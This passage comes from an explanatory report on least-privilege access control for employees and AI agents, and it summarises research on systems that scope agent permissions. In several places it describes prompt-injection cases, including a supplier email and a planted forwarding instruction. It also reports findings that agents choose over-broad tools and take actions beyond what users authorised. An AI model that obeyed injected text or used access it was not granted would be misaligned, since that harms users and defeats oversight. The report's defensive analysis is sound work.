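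Microsoft has since cleaned up its own systems as part of its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported that the whole programme had taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working for 11 months. By then the company had removed 6.3 million tenants, which are separate cloud environments with their own accounts and settings. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reported that the company had also shut down 1.4 million unused apps and withdrawn public access to more than 732,000 resources.

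Removing unused apps is the easy part of trimming, like closing the account of someone who never logs in. Neither announcement gives a figure for how much of the employees' access is temporary or how much of it they need. Microsoft did conclude that security measures last only if they are "continuously validated, not periodically audited", which favours automatic trimming over quarterly reviews.

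### Paying for access

Expiry and trimming don't give a manager any reason to refuse a request. In the earlier model, the manager approved too much because the firm bore nearly all the risk. If the manager's team had a limited risk budget, each approval would leave less for later requests.

JASON, a scientific panel that advises the US Defense Department, proposed a budget of this kind for classified information in 2004. The Washington Times (2004) reported that the panel found the existing rules so rigid that soldiers often bypassed them. People under-classified documents so they could carry them between meetings.

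The JASON panel argued that the country could tolerate losing a certain number of secret documents each year, according to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004). That number had to be above zero because every operation carries some risk. The panel said officials should then share more information until the risk reached the agreed limit. Least privilege sets no acceptable level of risk, and an organisation that follows it keeps cutting access until only what the work requires is left.

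Parkinson and colleagues explain that one token represented the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance see one document on a screen for one day. A paper copy would require more tokens because its holder can walk out with it. If a paper copy required five tokens, for example, an analyst with 200 tokens a year could view 200 documents on screen or print 40. The panel suggested renewing the tokens annually, and anyone who ran out would have to ask a manager for more.

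Such a budget limits the damage even if nobody knows which employees are dishonest, since a spy with 200 tokens cannot copy the whole archive. But somebody has to set the prices. Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007) replied in *Trading in Risk* that every access system relies on guesses about risk, and that tokens at least make the guesses explicit. They also claimed that the damage would be limited even if the guesses were wrong. In fact, only the number of tokens would stay limited. If every price is ten times too low, the organisation will take ten times the risk it intended.

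Molloy and colleagues also suggested that employees could buy and sell tokens. In their simulations, a market balanced risk and benefit better than other ways of distributing the tokens. But the simulated employees were rational and could estimate what each piece of access was worth to them. Secrecy News pointed out that the JASON panel did not examine what might stop agencies from adopting its plan.

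Salim and colleagues combined budgets with roles. In their model, employees pay for every permission they use from a budget that the employer renews at intervals. Leaving out an extra charge for using powerful roles, the price is

price = *m* × *c*

where *c* is the cost of the worst harm someone could do with the permission. The multiplier *m* is 1 if the permission belongs to the employee's role and higher if it does not. It is infinite for combinations of permissions that the employee must never have.

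Suppose a nurse has a budget of 100 points a week, and opening a record uses 1 point on her own ward and 5 anywhere else. She can open 75 records on her ward and five elsewhere without asking anyone, but she cannot download 10,000.

The employer then has to predict only how much access the nurse will need, not which permissions she will use. Suppose there are 100 equally priced permissions, each with an independent one in ten chance of being needed once in a given period. She will need ten on average, and a budget for 16 will be enough about 98% of the time. To be equally sure with standing access, the employer would have to give her all 100, because withholding even one would leave a 10% chance that she lacks something she needs. But needs are not independent in a major accident, when a whole ward may need unusual access at once. In Salim and colleagues' model, an employee with nothing left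 in her budget gets no access, which would be especially harmful during an accident.

Salim and colleagues had not tested the model on people, and they had doubts about how people would behave. Employees would have to weigh each use of a permission against what they might need later. Some might save their budget by not looking at information they needed for their work. In a hospital, much of the harm from that caution would fall on the patient.

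Others might spend whatever remained of their budget just before it expired. They could not exceed their limit, but their spending would no longer show how much access they needed. Salim and colleagues wanted administrators to learn this from unspent budgets, and employees who spent everything on the last day would all seem to need more.

Administrators would also have to set a price for every task and estimate how often each employee would perform it. A printed page is easy to price, but opening a medical record is harder because the price depends on the harm that misuse could do. *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control* notes that research had concentrated on how to build budgets into access control and had neglected how large the budgets should be.

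Prices might also attract misuse, because a very expensive record probably belongs to someone famous. The employer could prevent this by hiding the prices and budgets, which would also spare employees the calculations, but employees would then have no reason to choose the safer option, such as sending a patient's record by encrypted email. Parkinson and colleagues now propose budgets for AI agents, which can compare prices at every step without getting tired.

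### Technical limits and human costs

One way to separate the technical problems from the human ones is to ask which would remain if staff had unlimited time.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Cost in staff time | What more time would not fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just-in-time access | Nobody removes old permissions | Asking, waiting and approving | Intruders can make requests with a stolen login |
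| Emergency override | Nobody can foresee every need | Checking the reasons afterwards | Misuse through ordinary access triggers no override |
| Trimming by use | Over-grants bring no complaints | Restoring permissions removed by mistake | Logs omit some operations and all future needs |
| Pricing | Approvers do not bear the risk | Setting prices and weighing each use | Nobody knows the true chance of misuse |

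The main obstacle to just-in-time access and emergency override was the work they required of people. Computers can easily withdraw a permission after an hour or record that a doctor used the override, but people have to make the requests and read the records. Pricing has the same problem, and it also requires knowledge that neither computers nor extra staff can supply.

Trimming has the most serious technical limit, because an employer cannot tell from a log of past work what an employee will need next. This matters less if the employee can get a missing permission back in minutes. To trim access safely, an employer therefore also needs a fast way to grant temporary access, and must accept the work that running it creates for people.

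## How does an AI agent differ from an employee as a holder of permissions?

An employer can restrict an AI agent's access much more easily than an employee's, because software can read the agent's task and issue only the permissions that task needs. But excess access is more dangerous when an agent holds it, because agents use permissions that most employees would leave alone. Making access easier to restrict may not be enough. Programmers have written down the tasks of GitHub's automated build jobs in files for years, yet nearly all the jobs in one large study had too much access.

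### Why agents should be easier to restrict

Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that organisations settled for role-based permissions because changing an employee's permissions for every task would take people too much time. An agent receives its task as text, so a program can read it, predict which permissions the task needs, and issue them before the agent starts. This takes milliseconds instead of days in a ticket queue.

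Suppose the payments clerk tells an agent to pay invoice 4417. A program could give the agent permission only to read that invoice, read its supplier's record and create one payment. No manager could do this for the clerk herself, who may pay 40 invoices a day and never writes down which one she is about to open.

Withdrawing access is just as easy. Noyan suggests creating an agent for a single task, with exactly the permissions it needs, and shutting it down when the task ends. This prevents permission creep, because the agent doesn't exist long enough to be promoted or cover for a colleague, and it leaves no old account for a successor to inherit.

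An agent that runs permanently loses this advantage. According to Noyan, many companies give an agent credentials for everything its role might need and leave them in place even when the agent is idle. Somebody can add a permission for a new kind of task and forget to remove it, just as with an employee.

Reading the task also creates a weakness, because an attacker may have written part of it. If the clerk pastes a supplier's email into her request, the email could contain an instruction to export the supplier list, and the program might grant the export permission. Noyan accepts this risk. But the program grants permissions before the agent starts, so malicious text that the agent finds later cannot add to them.

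### What refusing an agent costs

In the earlier model, an employee without a permission lost four hours of work, while granting it added $100 a year to the firm's expected losses. The manager would refuse the permission only if the firm made them bear more than $3 million of any loss.

If a program can issue the missing permission in a tenth of a second, the delay costs about a fifth of a cent. The manager would then refuse standing access even if their share of a loss were only $25, so the conflict of interest between manager and firm almost disappears.

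It returns when a person has to approve each request, especially since an agent may need a permission far more often than an employee does. Suppose an agent performs 20 tasks every working day, or 5,000 a year, and each one needs the same permission:

| How the agent gets the permission | Delay per task | Yearly cost at $80 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A program issues it | 0.1 seconds | $11 |
| The user clicks "approve" | 30 seconds | $3,333 |
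| An administrator handles a ticket | 4 hours | $1.6 million |

The last figure is too high in practice, because the user would do something else while waiting. But even the clicks cost far more than the $100 a year in expected losses from standing access. Leaving the permission in place would be cheaper unless agents made misuse more than 33 times as likely.

Users also have little reason to read each request carefully. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But people who approve almost every request will probably stop reading them closely.

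Issuing permissions automatically still requires some human help. Noyan's program withheld a necessary permission in about a fifth of its test tasks. At that rate, a person would have to help with roughly 1,000 of the 5,000 tasks, which would cost about $700 a year if each took 30 seconds. Limiting the agent to what each task needs is worth that cost only if it reduces expected losses by more than $700 a year.

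### Why excess access is more dangerous with agents

In Oso's *Least Privilege Manifesto*, Neray argues that agents lack the slowness and judgement that made employees' unused access tolerable. Employees never use much of their excess access, partly because they may not know they have it. An agent works from a list of its tools, so it is more likely to use one it doesn't need.

Ordinary programs also leave most of their permissions unused, but only because nobody wrote code that uses them. An agent chooses its next step, as a person does, and carries it out as fast as a program would.

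Neray says that an agent can do more damage in ten minutes than a person can in a year, which is plausible for copying files. Neray describes thousands of files a minute as normal for an agent. At 2,000 a minute, an agent could read 20,000 files in ten minutes, as many as an employee who opens 80 every working day reads in a year. Time limits therefore protect less against agents, because an hour of temporary access is enough to copy 120,000 files. An alarm that goes off when a clerk opens too many records would also be useless if an agent's normal work set it off all day.

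Copies of an agent can fail together. Suppose an attacker sends a malicious email to 100 employees, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of falling for it. The attacker will probably fool nobody, and will very rarely fool more than one. A hundred copies of the same agent are likely to respond to the email in similar ways. If they all respond identically, there is a one in a thousand chance that it works on all 100, and otherwise it works on none. The average number of failures is 0.1 in both cases, but 100 failures at once are far more likely with the agents.

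Different agents can also combine permissions that look harmless separately. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes mapping which agents can influence one another. Two agents can be linked if they exchange messages, or if one can write to something the other reads. Parisel then counts the permissions of every agent that a given agent can reach, directly or through others.

In the payments office, one agent might read suppliers' emails and add notes to invoices, while another reads the notes and approves payments. A malicious email could then influence the second agent through the first one's notes. This would defeat the separation of duties even though neither agent holds both permissions, so a manager who reviewed each agent's permissions would find nothing wrong. Parisel's map can only identify where such influence is possible, and a link on it doesn't mean that one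 agent will mislead the other.

Agents are also harder to deter. An employee who misuses access may lose her job or go to prison, but neither threat deters an agent. Parkinson and colleagues note that an agent "has no fear of audit", so its owner has to enforce limits on its access instead of relying on it to behave. If a hospital allows broad access and checks the logs afterwards, the checks can reveal a faulty agent but won't deter it beforehand.

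Deterrence doesn't always work on people. It didn't stop the Ring employee who watched customers in their bedrooms. An agent also lacks some human motives for misuse, such as curiosity about a neighbour's medical history.

### Do agents choose more powerful tools than they need?

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use excess access even when nobody is attacking them. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated tasks. Each gives the agent a choice of six tools, three with narrow access and three with broader access than the task needs. For example, an agent answering a question about someone's calendar might use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that also opens emails and files. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task alone.

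The researchers caused calls to the narrow tools to fail with errors unrelated to permissions, such as lost connections. The agent had up to five turns to retry a tool, switch to another or stop. It failed the test if it used a broad tool before trying every suitable narrow one.

Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of the tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, had the highest failure rate at 65%, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet had the lowest at about 3%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3.5-397B is about 50 times as large as Qwen3-8B and still failed in about a third of the tasks.

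Many failures came only after a narrow tool had stopped working. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. An employee might well do the same after two failed attempts. Yang and colleagues did not test people, so their results don't prove that agents are worse than employees in this respect. But they are strong evidence that many agents will use excess access, at least when a broad tool offers a convenient way to finish the job.

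Training a model to refuse harmful requests did little to reduce its use of broad tools. After such training, one small Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 42% to 7%, but its use of broad tools rose from 50% to 61%. The requests in ToolPrivBench were harmless, so a model could learn to refuse dangerous ones without learning to choose narrow tools for ordinary work.

Instructions to prefer narrow tools reduced failures, but by less once tools began to fail. Yang and colleagues had more success with targeted training. They showed models examples of careful choices, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with narrow tools and penalised them most for using a broad tool without trying a narrow one first. This reduced Qwen3-8B's failure rate from 65% to 27%, with little change in its scores on general tests.

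A simpler remedy is to tell the agent how much access each tool has. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested this with eight models on the same 544 tasks. Labels showing each tool's access reduced the use of broad tools by up to 19 percentage points, or half, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not help. When also told to use the least access, the best-performing model completed 51% of tasks without a broad tool, up from 19%. In the other 49%, it either used a broad tool or did not finish. An employer can prevent the use of broad tools altogether by withholding them, provided it knows that the task doesn't require them.

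### Build jobs with readable tasks

GitHub's automated build jobs are an earlier test of whether readable tasks lead to narrow access. A programmer lists steps, such as fetching, compiling and testing a project's code, in a file called a workflow. GitHub runs the steps when a certain event occurs, such as a change to the code. Each job receives a temporary token that stops working when the job ends (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025, *Granite*). These jobs have all the advantages that Noyan sees in short-lived agents, since the task is in writing, software issues and withdraws the access, and no job lasts long enough to accumulate permissions.

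Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) classified 99.8% of 447,238 GitHub workflows as over-privileged in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*. GitHub gave every job permission to change the project by default. Only about 900 workflows specified any permissions, and 62% of those limited the job to reading.

The 99.8% doesn't prove that nearly every programmer was careless. GitHub introduced the permissions setting in April 2021, only about three months before the data end (GitHub, 2021). The researchers also treated the default as excessive without working out what each job needed. Some jobs have to change things, for example to publish a new version of a program. The sample probably contains more of these jobs than usual, because the researchers found their projects by searching for activity by GitHub's automated user.

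The study is better evidence of the power of defaults. Almost every job had broad access because programmers got it if they did nothing. GitLab, a rival service, did not by default let jobs change the code it hosted.

In February 2023, GitHub (2023) made read-only access the default for new organisations and projects but left existing ones on their old settings. Changing those would have stopped any job that relied on the broad default without declaring the access it needed, and GitHub would have had to deal with the complaints.

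Huang and Lin, in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, show how slowly programmers tightened access by choice. They compared the same 18,938 workflows in December 2022 and September 2024. All existed before GitHub changed the default, so the change did not affect them directly. The share that specified no permissions fell from 85% to 75%. Some owners may have restricted access in the project's settings instead, which this count would miss.

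After the change, the security company Palo Alto Networks checked the access that jobs actually received, using build logs from 2,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub. Four in five projects specified no permissions in their workflows, and 86% of those had too much access. So did 36% of the projects that did specify permissions. Popular projects tend to be old, so many had probably kept the original default.

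Part of the difficulty is that even a readable file may not show which permissions a job needs. Many steps only name a component that somebody else wrote, and Palo Alto Networks found no central list of the permissions such components require. The permissions a component needs may also vary from one run to the next. Moazen and colleagues describe a component that lists changed files. It needs permission to read a proposed change when a proposal triggers the job, but none when a programmer updates the code directly.

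GitHub also gives every step in a job the same permissions. Moazen and colleagues estimated that 46% of 12,915 jobs, from data collected in October 2026, gave at least one step a permission that only another step needed. The 99.8% figure measures something different, so comparing the two does not show how much access fell. Some of the excess was harmless. Of 39 jobs the researchers ran, 38 had excess access, but only 14 did once they ignored permission to read public information.

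In 2026, attackers hid malicious code in software packages that build jobs used. The code took the jobs' tokens and used the tokens' write access to publish stolen passwords and keys in the victims' projects.

Programmers had little reason to prevent this in advance, because tightening a working job's permissions, like automatic trimming, brings blame if something breaks and little credit otherwise. In June 2023, GitHub released a tool that watches a job and recommends the minimum permissions, which made the work easier but still left it to the programmer (GitHub, 2023). With a read-only default, the programmer instead has to add permissions, because a job that needs more access fails without them. Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows*, similarly concluded that defaults and common habits influence workflows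 more than official advice does. Only one of the 382 workflows they checked followed all ten practices they looked for.

Build jobs should have been easier to restrict than agents. A build job repeats the same steps, so a programmer could spend an hour working out its permissions and use them for thousands of runs, yet most programmers did not. An agent may get a different task every time, and nobody will work out the permissions by hand for each one. Unless a program does so automatically, the agent will have the default access.

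## Can permissions be worked out from an agent's task?

Software can work out most of an agent's permissions from its task, but it makes too many mistakes to run without someone to correct them. In the most detailed test so far, Noyan's system gave agents little excess access but withheld something they needed in 23% of tasks. Other systems do better by doing trial runs of tasks or by requiring users to say exactly what they want.

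### Three checks on every permission

Noyan's system grants a permission only if it passes three checks. Each department has a fixed list of every permission its agents may ever hold. A classifier, which is a small language model, scores how likely the task is to need each permission. A set of rules forbids dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests, which together would let an agent send company data to an outside website.

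The classifier requires a higher score to grant a riskier permission. At the setting Noyan recommends, the minimum score is 0.8 for high-risk permissions, 0.6 for medium-risk ones and 0.4 for low-risk ones.

The test used 600 artificial tasks from Noyan's earlier *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, set in six departments of an invented company. Each task is labelled with the permissions it needs, out of a possible 15, and an independent expert's labels agreed closely with these. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

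Suppose an engineer asks an agent to list the customers affected by yesterday's outage so that the support team can write to them. The agent only needs to read the database. In this example the department limit and the forbidden combination are Noyan's, but the task and the scores are invented:

| Permission | Engineering's limit | Classifier's score | Score needed | Forbidden combination? | Result |
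|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the database | allowed | 0.95 | 0.8 | no | granted |
| Make web requests | allowed | 0.85 | 0.8 | yes, with reading the database | refused |
| Send email outside the company | not allowed | 0.82 | 0.8 | – | refused |
| Read uploaded files | allowed | 0.05 | 0.4 or more | – | refused |

The classifier was wrong about web requests and email, perhaps because "outage" suggested checking a website and "write to them" suggested sending a message. The other two checks caught both mistakes. But no check can restore a permission the classifier has wrongly refused. If the classifier had scored the database at 0.75, the agent could not have done the task.

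### What the 84.4% means

To measure how much access the system removes, Noyan gives each high-risk permission a weight of 3, each medium-risk one 2 and each low-risk one 1. The 15 permissions then add up to

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31

In the example, the agent keeps one permission with a weight of 3, so the system has removed 28 of the 31, or 90% of the exposure. The averages over the 100 test tasks were:

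| Checks in use | Exposure removed | Tasks denied something they need |
|---|---|---|
| Department limit only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier only | 84.2% | 21% |
| Department limit and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 84.4% | 23% |

The middle column counts every permission removed, including those the task needed. Suppose the engineer had also asked the agent to check the hosting company's website for the time of the outage. The agent would then need web requests and could not finish the task, but the system would still score 90%. A system that refused everything would score 100%. Adding the department limit to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 percentage points only because, in two cases, the limit removed a permission the task needed.

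The result also looks better because Noyan compares the system with an agent that holds all 15 permissions. A company that already limited agents by department would start from an average exposure of 22.35. The classifier reduced exposure by 78.3% from that level.

According to Noyan's other figures, the average task kept permissions with a total weight of 4.85 after the department limit and the classifier, and only 0.53 of that was unneeded. The tasks required the other 4.32, so even a perfect system could not have scored above about 86%. By this measure the system leaves very little excess access, and its main weakness is that it denied 23% of tasks at least one permission they needed.

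Before running the experiments, Noyan decided that a usable system must deny a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. No setting met both conditions. The strictest reached a precision of 0.94 but denied a needed permission in 27% of tasks, and the most permissive did so in 16%, with a precision of 0.83. Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, after showing it six examples. It got the denials down to 10% of tasks, but its precision fell to 0.70.

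The result could also be different in a real company. The test had only 100 tasks, so the true rate of denials could plausibly be between 16% and 32%. The classifier was trained and tested on the same six departments, so it might do worse with a new one. Larger models also make mistakes about which permissions a task needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which leading models both withheld access that tasks needed and granted access they didn't need.

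### When permissions are too coarse

One permission, reading the database, accounted for a quarter of the classifier's over-grants. Noyan blames the permission more than the classifier. If one permission gives access to both the price list and the salary records, no classifier can grant the first without the second. Noyan proposes splitting it by how sensitive the data are. For a similar change to the external email permission, Noyan estimated that using a fixed list of approved cases instead of the classifier would have cut the share of tasks denied something from 21% to 18% and raised precision.

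The GitHub token in Parkinson and colleagues' example gives access to about 40 tools. If it covers, say, 50 repositories, it allows about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, but summarising one project's issues needs only two. Even a perfect prediction of what the task needs would not help if this were the only token available. GitHub does offer narrower tokens, but a person or a program has to pick the right one.

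Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, automate that choice. Their system doesn't read the task itself. The agent first submits a plan that lists the tools it intends to use, and MiniScope looks up which permissions would allow each step in the documentation that services such as Gmail publish. It then finds the set of permissions with the lowest total cost

minimise Σ *c*ᵥ*x*ᵥ

where *x*ᵥ is 1 if the set includes permission *v* and 0 if it does not, and *c*ᵥ is the number of operations that *v* allows. At least one chosen permission must cover each step of the plan.

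Choosing the narrowest permission for each step does not always give an agent the fewest operations overall. Suppose an agent has to read an invoice and a supplier's record. Permission A covers the invoice and allows five operations, and permission B covers the supplier's record and allows six others. Permission C covers both and allows eight. Choosing the narrowest permission for each step would give the agent A and B, which together allow 11 operations, when C alone would be enough.

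MiniScope asks the user to approve any new permission, then checks every step the agent takes and keeps the user's login out of its reach. Zhu and colleagues tested it on artificial requests for ten real applications, where it made agents 1–6% slower. They also asked language models to choose permissions for the same plans. Leading commercial models found the cheapest set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%, and the commercial models' mistakes were mostly over-grants. (MiniScope itself can't lose this comparison, because its own answer defines which set is cheapest.)

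The same calculation showed that six of the connections to outside services that ChatGPT and Claude already offered requested more access than their tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connection, for example, was described to users as read-only but requested permission for 50 operations, including deleting email, when 32 would have been enough.

Some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) built thousands of tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3% of the Google tasks had at least two candidates for the smallest set, each allowing something the other did not.

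One such task was to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. One permission that is enough for the task allows 286 operations in 10 services, including changing data in BigQuery. Another is read-only but allows 565 operations in 27 services. A company that worries about damaged data should choose the read-only permission, while one that worries about leaks might prefer the first. A program that only counts operations, as MiniScope does, would choose the first because it allows fewer operations, even though it can change data.

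Xu's tasks come from the tables, so the percentages may differ for the work people really give to agents. But the tasks show that least privilege sometimes requires judging which harm matters more. Models don't do this consistently well. When Xu had six leading models choose among sufficient sets of permissions, in 22% of decisions they picked one when another was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures.

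### Authorising one payment instead of all payments

Most permissions name a kind of operation without its details. To have an agent send $100 to Bob, a user has to let it make transfers, and the bank doesn't know which amount or recipient the user intended. Adding a permission for each amount and recipient would create far too many, much as defining roles by office and rank multiplies the number of roles. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called PAuth that authorises only the transfer the task describes.

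Suppose a user writes: "If my Citi balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." The user signs this text electronically so that the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy. At each bank, a language model translates the task into a short program, and ordinary software uses the program to work out which requests the bank should expect. Chase should expect one transfer to the user's Citi account, for a quarter of the Citi balance, and only if that balance is over $1,000.

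Chase still needs the balance but can't trust the agent to report it correctly, so Citi signs the balance it reports, say $1,200. The agent passes this on, and Chase checks the signature, calculates a quarter of the balance and accepts a transfer of exactly $300. If an attacker has tricked the agent into asking for $301, or into paying somebody else, Chase asks the user first.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 deliberately wrong requests, which changed amounts or recipients, used tools the task did not call for, or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634. It also let the agent complete all 100 tasks without asking the user anything, but only after the researchers had rewritten the vague ones. With the original wording, the user had to confirm something in 29 of the tasks. One of these asked the agent to add a new colleague to the "necessary channels" on Slack, an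 office messaging service. The rewritten version named the two channels.

The perfect score is therefore good evidence that PAuth can enforce an exact request, but people's requests are often vague. Sharma and colleagues treat vagueness as a separate problem and suggest that the agent restate the task in full for the user to confirm. The user then has to read carefully once per task, which is still better than approving each step, since 44 of the 100 tasks took at least three.

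PAuth also needs every service involved to cooperate. Each one has to pay for its own translation, which cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task, and each one sees the text of the whole task. In the example, Chase learns that the user's $300 payment was a quarter of what the user owed Citi.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

A vague request can also lead software to approve too much. Some coding agents have an automatic mode in which a language model, instead of the user, decides whether to approve each action. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) tested these permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and found that they approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

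Neither using a stronger model nor giving the checker more information about the situation consistently helped. This is because 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so the checker could not be expected to enforce them. When the researchers wrote the rules into the request and ran the tasks again, none of the three agents attempted an unauthorised action.

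This is encouraging, but somebody has to write the rules. A user who asks an agent to clean up old test servers may know that one belongs to another team but not think to mention it. Employees usually pick up such limits from colleagues, or know to ask. An employer could write down the limits that apply to every task, such as never touching another team's servers, but it would again struggle to list them all and keep the list up to date.

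### Removing tools to see what a task needs

Employers can't tell from a log whether an employee needs a permission or merely uses it. With an agent, they can find out by experiment, because the same task can be run many times with different tools missing. *PRISM* does this in a sandbox, a simulated system that resets after every run. It measures how much a task needs a tool as

need = (chance of success with the tool) − (chance of success without it)

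One test agent had to find out from the logs why a software release had failed and then file a bug report. Its success rate fell from 93% to 5% without the tool for reading stored files. Removing the terminal, which can run almost any command, made no clear difference, although the agent had used it in 31% of runs with full access. It had used the terminal to search the logs, and read a stored copy when the terminal was removed. A program that trims permissions based on use would have kept the terminal, which is the more dangerous of the two tools.

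Removing tools one at a time can give a misleading picture of which ones an agent needs. If a payments agent can look up bank details with either of two tools, it can still make the payment without one of them, but not without both. Testing every combination is impractical, since even 20 tools have more than a million. PRISM instead makes 512 trial runs on each set of tasks and trains a model to predict the results for other combinations. The model was right 88.7% of the time when one or two tools were missing, but 81.4% of the time when most were missing, and a restricted agent would work under conditions closer to the second case.

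PRISM then groups similar tasks into roles, about seven for each set of tasks, and a program assigns each new task to a role by reading its description. An agent therefore receives the tools for a type of task, which may be more than its own task needs. But unlike role mining for employees, the method builds roles from evidence of need and doesn't copy existing excess. Over 325 tasks from three public benchmarks, the results were:

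| | All tools | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| Average number of tools available | 45.7 | 9.9 |
| High-risk tools an attacker could reach | 100% | 15.9% |

The 15.9% is an estimate of how far an attacker could get by using one tool's output to operate the next, starting from the worst possible point. It can't be compared with Noyan's result, although both systems seem to achieve a reduction of about 84%, because Noyan's figure counts permissions by risk and PRISM's counts only the dangerous tools within an attacker's reach.

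The researchers also tried 486 planted attacks from one of the three benchmarks. With all tools available, 58.2% of the attacks led to a high-risk action, compared with 6.1% under PRISM.

The restrictions seem to have interfered with the work much less than in Noyan's test, since the drop in completed tasks was small enough to be due to chance. This may be partly because PRISM ran real agents, which can find another way to finish when a tool is missing, as the one reading the logs did. Noyan compared the classifier's answers with a list and counted a task as denied if anything on the list was missing, though some of those tasks might have succeeded anyway.

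The results of the experiments depend on how realistic the sandbox is. A company can't rehearse payments with its real bank, and a simulated bank will not produce every problem that comes up in practice. The measure also leaves out any benefit of a tool beyond finishing the task. Suppose an agent checks a supplier's bank details against an official register before paying. If all the details in the sandbox are correct, removing access to the register won't lower the success rate, and the company will wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't need that access.

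Similar experiments can find unneeded actions as well as unneeded permissions. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people download to teach an agent a new kind of task. Its program removes a suspicious action and checks whether the agent can still do what the user asked. It also checks whether the user's request permitted the action. About one in ten skills (6,590 of 68,312) did something excessive in at least one task. One skill, which was supposed to chart how long its user had spent on focused work, also collected the history of commands typed on the computer and sent reports to an outside account on the messaging service Telegram.

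Whether an action is excessive can depend entirely on the request. Wu and colleagues describe a skill that analyses a code project and sends a report to an outside address. Sending the report is part of the job if the user asked for it to be shared, but it is a leak if the user asked only for a summary on their own computer. A fixed set of permissions for the skill would either block the first request or allow the leak in the second.

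### Task text written by an attacker

Noyan's classifier would grant whatever a poisoned task description appeared to need. If an attacker defeated it completely, the department limit would still apply, but the average exposure would rise from 4.85 to 22.35.

The forbidden combinations are meant for this situation. In Noyan's test, the classifier never let through anything they had to remove. Without the classifier, they would reduce the exposure of three of the six departments by 11.5–13.6%, but they would also block 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions in a forbidden combination and lost it because the department's limit included both. All 600 tasks were harmless, so the test also did not measure how often an attacker would succeed.

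*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system designed to keep an attacker's text out of the decision about what an agent may do. A language model writes a set of rules for each task. It sees the user's request and a few things the developer considers safe, such as folder names and colleagues' addresses, but never the contents of emails or files. Ordinary software then checks each of the agent's actions against the rules.

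For example, when Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the rules let it send messages only from her account, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It can't delete anything. The agent still reads the emails, and one may mislead it, but nothing in an email can change the rules.

Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 office tasks and ran each one five times:

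| Rules | Tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed: anything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Written by Conseca for each task | 12.0 |
| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0 |

They also planted an email telling the agent to forward all messages about urgent security problems to another address. Without any rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task but one, in which the user had asked the agent to do whatever the urgent emails requested. The test is small, but it suggests that rules written for each task can stop this kind of attack while letting the agent do about as much as it could under a loose fixed rule.

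The exception is harder to deal with because when a manager's email describes the task, a program can't tell which permissions the task needs without reading the email. But if the program reads it, whoever wrote the email can influence the permissions. Conseca avoids this risk by not reading the email, so it can't write accurate rules for such a task. Employees face the same problem when an email appears to come from their manager, but they can phone the manager to check.

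Conseca also trusts everything in the user's own request, which may include text the user has pasted from elsewhere. The five systems differ in what they rely on and in what protection is left if an attacker has influenced it:

| System | What it relies on | Protection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Noyan's | The task description | Department limit and forbidden combinations |
| PRISM | The task description, to choose a role | The agent gets only the tools in that role |
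| Conseca | The request and selected safe information | A person can review the rules before the agent starts |
| MiniScope | The agent's plan | The user has to approve new permissions |
| PAuth | The text the user signed | None, if the user signed without noticing |

Three of the five rely on a person reading carefully as the last protection. MiniScope does so most often. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm something for between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. MiniScope also can't stop an attacker who needs no new permission. Once a user has allowed an agent to send email, MiniScope won't prevent it from sending a message to the wrong person.

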